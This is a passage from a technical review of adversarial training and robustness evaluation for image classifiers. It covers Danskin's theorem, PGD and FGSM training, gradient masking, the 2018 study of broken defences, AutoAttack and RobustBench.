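The right-hand side is the ordinary training gradient at the altered image. A small change in the weights affects the loss directly at δ\* and indirectly by moving δ\*. The indirect effect vanishes to first order because either the loss is flat in every direction δ\* can move, or δ\* is stuck in a corner of the ball.

Suppose a model has one weight θ and its loss is g = θδ − δ²/2, where the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1 to maximize the loss. When θ = 0.5, the attacker's best choice is δ = 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.125. With δ held at 0.5, the slope of the loss in θ is 0.5. If θ rises to 0.51, the loss at the old δ rises to 0.13000, and the new maximum, at δ = 0.51, is 0.13005. Adjusting δ gains the attacker only 0.00005, so the slope computed with δ held fixed is the correct slope for the maximum loss.

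Real networks break the theorem's assumptions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so their slope jumps at zero. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several values, have similar kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) extends the theorem to many functions with kinks, but still requires a true maximum.

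PGD isn't guaranteed to find the input that maximizes the loss. Liang and colleagues use a single ReLU unit to show how this can harm training. The unit's loss is max(θx′, 0)², where the attacker chooses x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the true maximum is at x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its slope in θ is 2, so training on that input would reduce θ. But the loss is flat in x′ at x′ = 0, so an attack can stop there, where the loss and its slope in θ are both 0. Training then stops at θ = 1, although the attacker can still cause a loss of 1.

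Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of changes around it. The theorem applies to that smaller set, so the weight update reduces the loss for an attacker restricted to it. If the local maximum is a real adversarial example, the update at least makes progress against that example. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, but defends the method because it works in practice, at least against the type of change used in training.

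### When two attacks tie

Several changes can also attain the same maximum. For this case, Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of these changes reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false.

*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* presents a counterexample to the corollary that moving the weights against the gradient at a worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser, including δ = 1, where the slope in θ is 1. A step against that slope makes θ negative, which raises |θ|. The corollary's proof establishes that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along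 the gradient. It doesn't follow, as the proof requires, that the loss falls when they move the opposite way, because at a kink it can rise in both directions.

In that example θ = 0 is already the best weight, but the same thing can happen when improvement is possible. Suppose two attacks on an image cause the same loss, and the loss gradients with respect to two weights are (3, 1) for attack A and (−2, 1) for attack B. A small step of size η against A's gradient lowers A's loss by 10η but raises B's by 5η, so the worst-case loss increases. Adding 0.4 times A's gradient to 0.6 times B's gives (0, 1), and a step of size η against this mixture lowers both losses by η.

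Latorre and colleagues built their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi collects a finite set of adversarial examples and looks for the best combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, DDi training was more stable than PGD training and improved robustness faster early on. But PGD training gave better results on networks that use ReLU and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using batch statistics), and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

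Exact ties may be rare on real images, but near-ties are probably common, since PGD runs from different starting points find different changes with similar losses. A weight update of ordinary size that lowers the loss for one change could then raise it for another. This does less harm if the loss is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any change that maximises the loss is a subgradient of the worst-case loss (the slope of a line or plane that touches it from below). Small enough steps against a subgradient bring the weights closer to the best ones even when the loss briefly rises. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the evidence that the training loop works comes from experiments. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily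 throughout training.

### The exact solution for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, nobody needs PGD to find the inner maximum. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the score be w·x + b, and let the margin m = y(w·x + b) be positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which rises as the margin falls, so the worst attack is the one that lowers the margin most. As with the linear score that motivated FGSM, an attacker within an ℓ∞ ball can lower it by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is therefore

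ln(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

The min-max problem is now an ordinary minimisation in which each margin shrinks by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the weight vector. With an ℓ2 ball, the margin shrinks by ε‖w‖₂ instead.

An image is safe if m/‖w‖₁ is greater than ε. Doubling w and b doubles both the margin m and the attacker's effect on it, so the ratio stays the same and making all the weights larger doesn't help. Adversarial training therefore has to change which inputs the classifier relies on.

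Suppose classifier A puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 weak inputs and has a margin of 2 on a typical image. Classifier B puts a weight of 3 on one strong input and has a margin of 1.5. A has the lower loss on clean images, 0.13 versus 0.20. An attack with ε = 0.25 lowers A's margin by 2.5, to −0.5, and B's by 0.75, to 0.75. This raises A's loss to 0.97 and B's to 0.39, so adversarial training favors B even though ordinary training favors A.

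Using an input whose connection to the label is weaker than ε lowers a linear model's worst-case margin. Suppose the only input is 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1, and ε = 0.3. A positive weight w gives a worst-case margin of 0.1w − 0.3w = −0.2w, and a negative weight of the same size gives a lower one, so the best weight is zero.

A procedure that alternates complete attacks with complete retraining never finds that weight. While w is positive, the attack shifts the input of class +1 from 0.1 to −0.2. Retraining on the shifted data makes w negative, so the next attack shifts the same input to 0.4. Retraining then makes w positive again, and the cycle repeats. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that such alternation may fail to converge for a linear classifier, even though the game has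 a unique, robust equilibrium. The training loop takes only one small weight step per attack, so in this example w would move towards zero and then hover around it.

### Why training on FGSM examples failed

FGSM training costs only about twice as much as ordinary training, so it was the natural method to try on large datasets. Mądry and colleagues compared it with PGD training on two CIFAR-10 networks, a standard residual network (labelled "simple") and a version with layers ten times as wide. The budget was 8/255, and the table gives accuracy on all 10,000 test images:

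| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM after a small random step | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

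The FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, but PGD fooled them on every test image. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen accuracy on attacked images exceed clean accuracy on ImageNet and called the effect label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example built using the true label but misclassifies one built without it.

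FGSM uses the true label to make a simple, predictable change to the image. In the linear case, the attacker subtracts ε · sign(w) from every image of class +1 and adds it to every image of class −1, so the pattern reveals the label. A deep network can learn to detect a similar pattern, which stands out more as ε grows. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label or took several steps. They advised against testing defences with FGSM and recommended one-step attacks that use the network's predicted label instead.

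Leaked labels can't be the whole explanation, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never used the true label. At small budgets, the attack step, which was meant to raise the loss, slightly lowered it. Kurakin and colleagues also avoided the true label when they trained their final ImageNet model, using single steps towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. This model was about 74% accurate under the same one-step attack at a budget of 16 out of 255, compared with 77.6% on clean images. Under the iterative version of the attack, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended model.

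Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to the training objective. FGSM training minimises the loss at the point where a single step lands. The loss there can be low because it is low throughout the ball, in which case the model is robust. It can also be low because the loss surface curves so sharply near each image that the gradient points the attack somewhere harmless, while other points in the ball still have high loss. This second case is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them.

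To find out which had happened, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test images. On an ordinary Inception v3 model, the single step reached on average 19% of the loss from an iterative attack. On the adversarially trained model this fell to 7%, and the directions of the two attacks became almost unrelated. The trained model's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary model's, so a flat loss surface can't explain the weaker attack. Undefended models could also easily classify the images that the single step produced from adversarially trained models. Training had made the single-step attack itself weaker, so overfitting to one kind of adversarial example can't fully explain the result.

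They suggested that an attacker first take a small random step, to get away from the sharp curvature, and then apply FGSM. This worked well on their ImageNet models but only reduced the accuracy of the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the table from 95.1% to 95.0%. Adversarial examples from another network exposed the weakness more clearly. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a separately trained, undefended wide network and tested other networks on the resulting images. The FGSM-trained wide network classified 56.5% of them correctly, and the PGD-trained one 86.0%.

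FGSM is a reasonable training attack when ε is small, because the loss is then often close to linear across the ball and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. FGSM images also lie at exactly distance ε from the originals, which may be why Kurakin and colleagues found that training with a fixed ε gave robustness only at that value. They drew a random ε for each image to avoid this. PGD can stop anywhere in the ball, and the PGD-trained networks did at least as well at smaller values of ε as at the one used in training. Later researchers got single-step training to work at larger values of ε with a random start and careful tuning.

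### Network capacity

Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on iterative attacks, but their models gained no robustness and lost clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of model size.

A robust classifier must assign the same label to every point in the ball around each image. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the squares of side 2ε around those points. A boundary that avoids all the squares can need many more bends, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

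On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a small network, which had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks classified digits well after ordinary training, but after PGD training at ε = 0.3 they assigned every image to the same class.

This outcome is a useless solution to the min-max problem. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 on every image, and no attack can change that loss. If every more informative function that the network can represent has a higher worst-case loss, training will converge to the constant answer. The linear classifier above also gives a constant answer when its only input is weaker than ε, because its best weight is then zero.

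Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss under PGD training. They also resisted single-step attacks better after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The extra capacity mainly recovered clean accuracy that the smaller network had lost. Kurakin and colleagues found a smaller effect on ImageNet, where single-step adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in the original network and by 0.6 in one with two more blocks of layers.

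### The original results

Mądry and colleagues reported these results for their largest networks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| PGD in training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2/255 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Strongest PGD test | 100 steps, 20 starts | 20 steps |
| Robust accuracy in that test | 89.3% | 45.8% |

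Later methods have surpassed these scores, which are now mainly of historical interest. The attack turned about 10% of the MNIST network's correct answers into wrong ones, and about 48% of the CIFAR-10 network's. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Attacks transferred from other networks were less effective, and accuracy stayed at or above 95.4% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

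MNIST may be an unusually easy case. Nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1, so at ε = 0.3 an attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 or lower a white one to no lower than 0.7. Rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 then removes the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding without adversarial training gave about the same robustness as adversarial training.

The adversarially trained MNIST network had learned something close to simple rounding. When Mądry and colleagues inspected its first layer, only 3 of the 32 filters were in use, and each had a single nonzero weight. These filters set every pixel below a threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. Sparse weights also suit the linear formula, since they keep the ℓ1 norm small. Yet when they built such features into a network by hand and trained it in the ordinary way, PGD fooled it on every test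 image. The hand-built features also copied patterns from later layers, so this doesn't directly contradict the result for simple rounding, but it shows that copying the visible features of a robust network isn't always enough.

### What a low adversarial loss would guarantee

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small ρ(θ) would guarantee robustness to every attack limited to changes in S, including attacks that nobody has invented, because the maximum covers all of those changes. The cross-entropy loss on a misclassified image is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so any image that an allowed change can cause the network to misclassify has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69. Since ρ(θ) is the average worst-case loss, the share of such images is at most ρ(θ)/0.69. If ρ(θ) were 0.07, no attacker limited to changes in S could fool the network on more than about 10% of images.

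PGD gives only a lower bound on ρ, because the loss at the points it reaches can't exceed the true maximum. If the average loss at those points is 0.07, they fool the network on at most 10% of the images, but a better attack could fool it on any number of them. For example, a network trained with FGSM had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. During training, the measured loss can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding the maximum, and the loss curve looks the same in both cases. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) makes a related argument, that adversarial training is hard to monitor without a measure of how well the attack has solved the inner problem.

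Even if PGD had found every maximum, the CIFAR-10 network would have been far from any such guarantee. It misclassified 54.2% of the test images under attack, so its true adversarial loss averaged over the test set was at least 0.542 × 0.69, or about 0.38.

Cevher objects to using cross-entropy for both the attack and the weight updates. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error, so minimising it in the weight updates forces the error down too. But an attacker can raise this bound without raising the error, as his example with the picture of a dog shows. Cevher and his co-workers therefore propose training in which the attacker maximises the margin loss and the weight updates still minimise cross-entropy. This removes the mismatch between loss and error, but the attacker still has to search for the maximum of a deep network's loss within the ball of allowed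 perturbations.

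## How robustness is tested, and why PGD became the standard

"The PGD benchmark" can mean the attack, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against it, or their colour-image test setting, CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A claim that a defence "beats PGD" may mean that it withstood the attack or that it scored higher than the Mądry network. Even a weak defence can withstand the attack if PGD searches poorly for adversarial examples.

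PGD is a short loop that takes little compute and works well on many networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call it the most popular test of robustness for these reasons. The adversarially trained networks became a baseline because anyone could download and attack them, and because they stayed robust when most rival defences failed. CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 probably became the standard setting because robust accuracies are comparable only on the same data at the same budget. CIFAR-10 images are also small enough for long attacks, and a change of 8/255 should leave an image's true label unchanged.

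*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) warns that some new attacks may overfit to the few networks that researchers reuse for testing. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 network, the strongest known attack beat the runner-up by only 0.03 percentage points, so results on this network alone are weak evidence of which attack is better in general.

### The 2018 test of nine defences

The Mądry network owes much of its reputation to a study of competing defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially under the threat models specified in the defences' own papers. The other two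 used forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks failed to disprove their robustness claims.

| Defence | Cause of masking | Data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered gradients | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered gradients | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered gradients | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic gradients | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
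| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic gradients | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing gradients | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing gradients | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The perturbation budgets differ between rows. PGD adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, about 8/255, while cascade adversarial training kept 15% at half that budget.

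A network can learn to mask its gradients, as the FGSM-trained networks did. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes it unavoidable.

Shattered gradients come from an operation that has no slope or a misleading one. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient.

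Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. If the gradient points upwards, the attacker can raise a pixel from 0.52 to 0.551 under a budget of 8/255. The defence rounds this to 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the classifier receives a change about three times as large as the budget.

Thermometer encoding had a claimed robust accuracy of 50% alone and 80% with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone does better than 30%, so adding the encoding lowered robustness. The combined network had trained against an attack too weak to find the most damaging changes.

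Stochastic gradients come from defences that act at random, for example by resizing and padding an image differently on each run. A gradient from one run reflects only that run's random choices, so Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs. Against random resizing, EOT lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten of ten runs.

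Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long computation before it classifies the image. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby. Backpropagating through every stage of that search gives gradients that are too small to use, but BPDA can skip the search on the backward pass. Attacking PixelDefend this way cut its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partially broken, uses a similar idea, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

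Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend, and had claimed much less robustness than the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding. Still, surviving one round of attacks doesn't prove a defence robust, because a different attack could break it.

### How a PGD test overstates robustness

A PGD test can miss adversarial examples by stopping too early. The Mądry CIFAR-10 network lost 4.2 points of accuracy when the attack went from 7 steps to 20. But extra steps don't help a badly tuned attack. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes and found that the loss usually levelled off early, below the value a better search reached.

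They also measured how much the step size and the loss function matter across 43 defended networks. With cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Automatically adjusting the step size lowered this to 54.00%. Also replacing cross-entropy with a new loss lowered it to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size on these networks.

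The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when a network is very confident, and a network can be confident merely because its scores are large. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's decisions but can make the gradient vanish. If the correct class scores 5 and the only other class scores 3, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is −0.12. With scores of 500 and 300, the slope is about −10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

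Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the input gradient was zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing its decisions.

The Mądry MNIST network shows how masking can mislead even careful evaluators. Mądry and colleagues trained it against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 and reported that it also kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 4.5. This result was surprisingly strong because changes of that size can confuse people too.

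Other attacks soon contradicted it. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that the network is highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes and to changes in a small number of pixels. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) traces PGD's failure to the thresholding filters in the network's first layer. One of them computes approximately

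ReLU(0.6 · (x − 0.3))

This filter protects black pixels from an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3, who can't raise them above the threshold. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 4.5 can turn 20 black pixels fully white, since √20 ≈ 4.47. But the filter's slope is zero at those pixels, so PGD has no gradient to follow for raising them. Attacks that use only the network's final label don't depend on the slope, and they found adversarial examples in directions orthogonal to those PGD explored.

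Restarting PGD many times only partly solved the problem. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares ℓ2 attacks on MNIST networks. Even with 10,000 random starts, the robust accuracy measured with PGD was on average about 10 points above the lowest value found by any attack, and about 50 points above it in the worst case. Gradient-based ℓ2 attacks did especially badly on networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training.

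Some retests changed the threat model instead. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, lifted the 0.3 limit on each pixel and fooled the network with little visible distortion, using an attack that keeps the total change small. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the network by rotating a digit by 20 degrees before running iterative FGSM. These results don't contradict the original ℓ∞ claim, but they show that it covers only a narrow set of changes to an image.

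### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without tuning the attack by hand. It runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings, applying each one only to the images on which the earlier ones failed. An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail.

The opening attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and reviews it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either condition holds:

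- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best point it has found. It explores the ball with large steps in the long opening stretch, then searches a smaller area in later stretches. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, as momentum.

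In the earlier two-variable example, with L = 1.2a + 0.8b − 2ab, a fixed step of 1 jumps between (0, 0) and (1, 1) forever. APGD without momentum starts with a step of 2 and soon alternates between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At most half of these moves raise the loss, so APGD halves the step to 1 and goes back to (0, 0). Steps of 1 never raise the loss, so APGD halves the step again, to 0.5, and reaches the maximum at (1, −1).

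The next attack is APGD with a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. In its untargeted form, with class scores z, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

Like the margin loss, DLR is positive only when the network is wrong. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the scores, so scores of 5, 3 and 1 for the correct class and its two nearest rivals give −2/4 = −0.5, and so do 500, 300 and 100. The targeted version replaces the largest wrong score with the score of a chosen class. AutoAttack runs it for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10.

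The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the correct class and a target class, treating the boundary as flat near the current point. It runs against nine target classes. It uses gradients of the scores, but in earlier tests it also worked on some networks with masked gradients.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It randomly changes square blocks of pixels, checks the network's scores, and keeps the changes that help the attack. It makes up to 5,000 attempts per image.

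The table gives the robust accuracy of five networks that Croce and Hein tested, under each of four attacks alone and under all four combined. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
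| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

APGD on cross-entropy barely affected the Atzmon and Pang networks, and FAB failed to fool the k-winners-take-all network on any image. But at least one attack worked well on each network. Targeted APGD was the most dependable across all the tests. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas APGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

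AutoAttack reduced the Mądry CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to within 0.01 points of the 44.03% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with a much longer search. On the MNIST network, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 88.56%, two points lower than either version of APGD did.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by 0.03 points relative to the published figure, which came from PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

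The retest also changed the ranking of defences. Among 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the Mądry network came tenth. Seven of the 15 networks ranked below it had published robust accuracies above its 47.04%. The most robust networks all used variations of adversarial training.

### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet these conditions:

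- Gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero, which excludes defences that round the input.
- The same input always gives the same output, which excludes randomised defences.
- The classifier runs no optimisation loop when it processes an image, which excludes most defences that first clean up or reconstruct the input.

These rules exclude the designs that caused masking in the 2018 study. A defence that breaks them may still be robust, but no standard attack tests such defences reliably. Croce and colleagues preferred to rank fewer defences and have the ranking be trustworthy, and they plan to relax the rules if better tests appear.

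Every entry needs a public paper and a copy of the network's weights, which may remain private. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a network without its weights, marked as unverified. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget for the two CIFAR datasets is 0.5. The leaderboard also marks networks that used extra training data, because the extra data gives them a clear advantage.

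AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that follows the rules. It measured the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy under attack at 18.50%, but running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one cut this to 7.40%. Square Attack had already beaten the white-box attacks by more than 10 points, which was a warning sign because a white-box attacker knows more and should do better. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks. A separate column on the leaderboard gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

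In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, which later methods have exceeded. The best entries then were still variants of PGD adversarial training. Croce and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't make a deployed system safe, because real attackers don't have to stay inside an ℓp ball.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack exploits the details of the defence under test. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether these evaluations were good enough by attacking 13 defences from leading conferences. They broke all 13 with existing techniques, though accuracy under attack did not always fall to 0%. Many of the defence papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it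 to the new one.

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to make gradients useless. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs in a layer are the largest, so the loss consists of many small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps to find the overall slope. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far higher accuracy under attack, so adding the defence had cancelled the benefit of the training.

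An attack on a defence that detects adversarial examples may need a different objective. The defence in *The Odds are Odd* adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift in an unusual way. The paper reported that this detected 71.4% of attacks, and its tests included PGD with EOT. But PGD produces images that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence, which makes them easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class. After they combined this objective with EOT, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the altered images.

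Complicated defences often have one weak component. Tramèr and colleagues studied a generative classifier that combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector, and that withstood standard attacks. They noticed that the random sampling alone made it misclassify an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

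They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein, who don't claim otherwise, recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Its fixed settings make comparisons fair, but they also let a researcher design a defence that happens to resist its four attacks. Defended robot policies have the same problem when researchers test them only on attacks prepared beforehand.

### How to read a robustness claim

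These checks draw on the advice of Athalye and colleagues and of Tramèr and colleagues:

1. **Does the claim state the data, norm, budget and attacker's knowledge?** "90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 with full white-box access" is testable, while "robust to PGD" is not.
2. **Did the attack have enough steps and restarts?** Restarts can often lower accuracy by 10 points or more. A defence that only makes each attack take ten seconds instead of one has not become more robust.
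3. **Does accuracy fall to zero as the budget grows?** The paper on the generative classifier reported accuracy above 0% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey, so its attacks were failing.
4. **Do stronger attacks do better?** Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones. If 100,000 random points in the ball include an adversarial example that PGD missed, the gradients are probably misleading.
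5. **Did the attack target the whole defence?** It should include any preprocessing and detectors, and it should average over any randomness.
6. **How did the authors combine several attacks?** As with restarts, they should count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.
7. **Does the evidence depend on transferred examples?** These usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.
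8. **Did anyone attack the final version?** If the authors change the defence after testing it, they need a new adaptive attack.
9. **Is ordinary adversarial training in the comparison?** Combining it with another defence can make it worse, as thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all did.

### What researchers accept in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual robustness test for image classifiers. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says researchers regard it as the most reliable evaluation so far. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool behind RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used robustness benchmark. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular because its fixed settings,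 varied attacks and convergence checks met earlier calls for better testing.

Researchers still use PGD regularly. Durgule describes accuracy under fixed-step PGD as a standard measure, but sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports PGD, CW and AutoAttack results together, and uses 10-step PGD to compare robust accuracy on the training and test sets. An attack that needs little compute is reasonable for that comparison because it measures the gap between two accuracies. For a new defence, PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness. It may overstate the accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network by only a few points, but the Pang network's accuracy was 89.48% under APGD on cross-entropy and 0% under targeted APGD.

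A paper that reports using AutoAttack may not have run the full version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, reduces the number of steps from 100 to 40, and tests only a quarter of the CIFAR images to save computing time. It acknowledges that the shorter attack misses some borderline images. A quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set is 2,500 images. When robust accuracy is near 50%, that gives a sampling error of about plus or minus two points, so a half-point lead over another paper's network could be due to chance.

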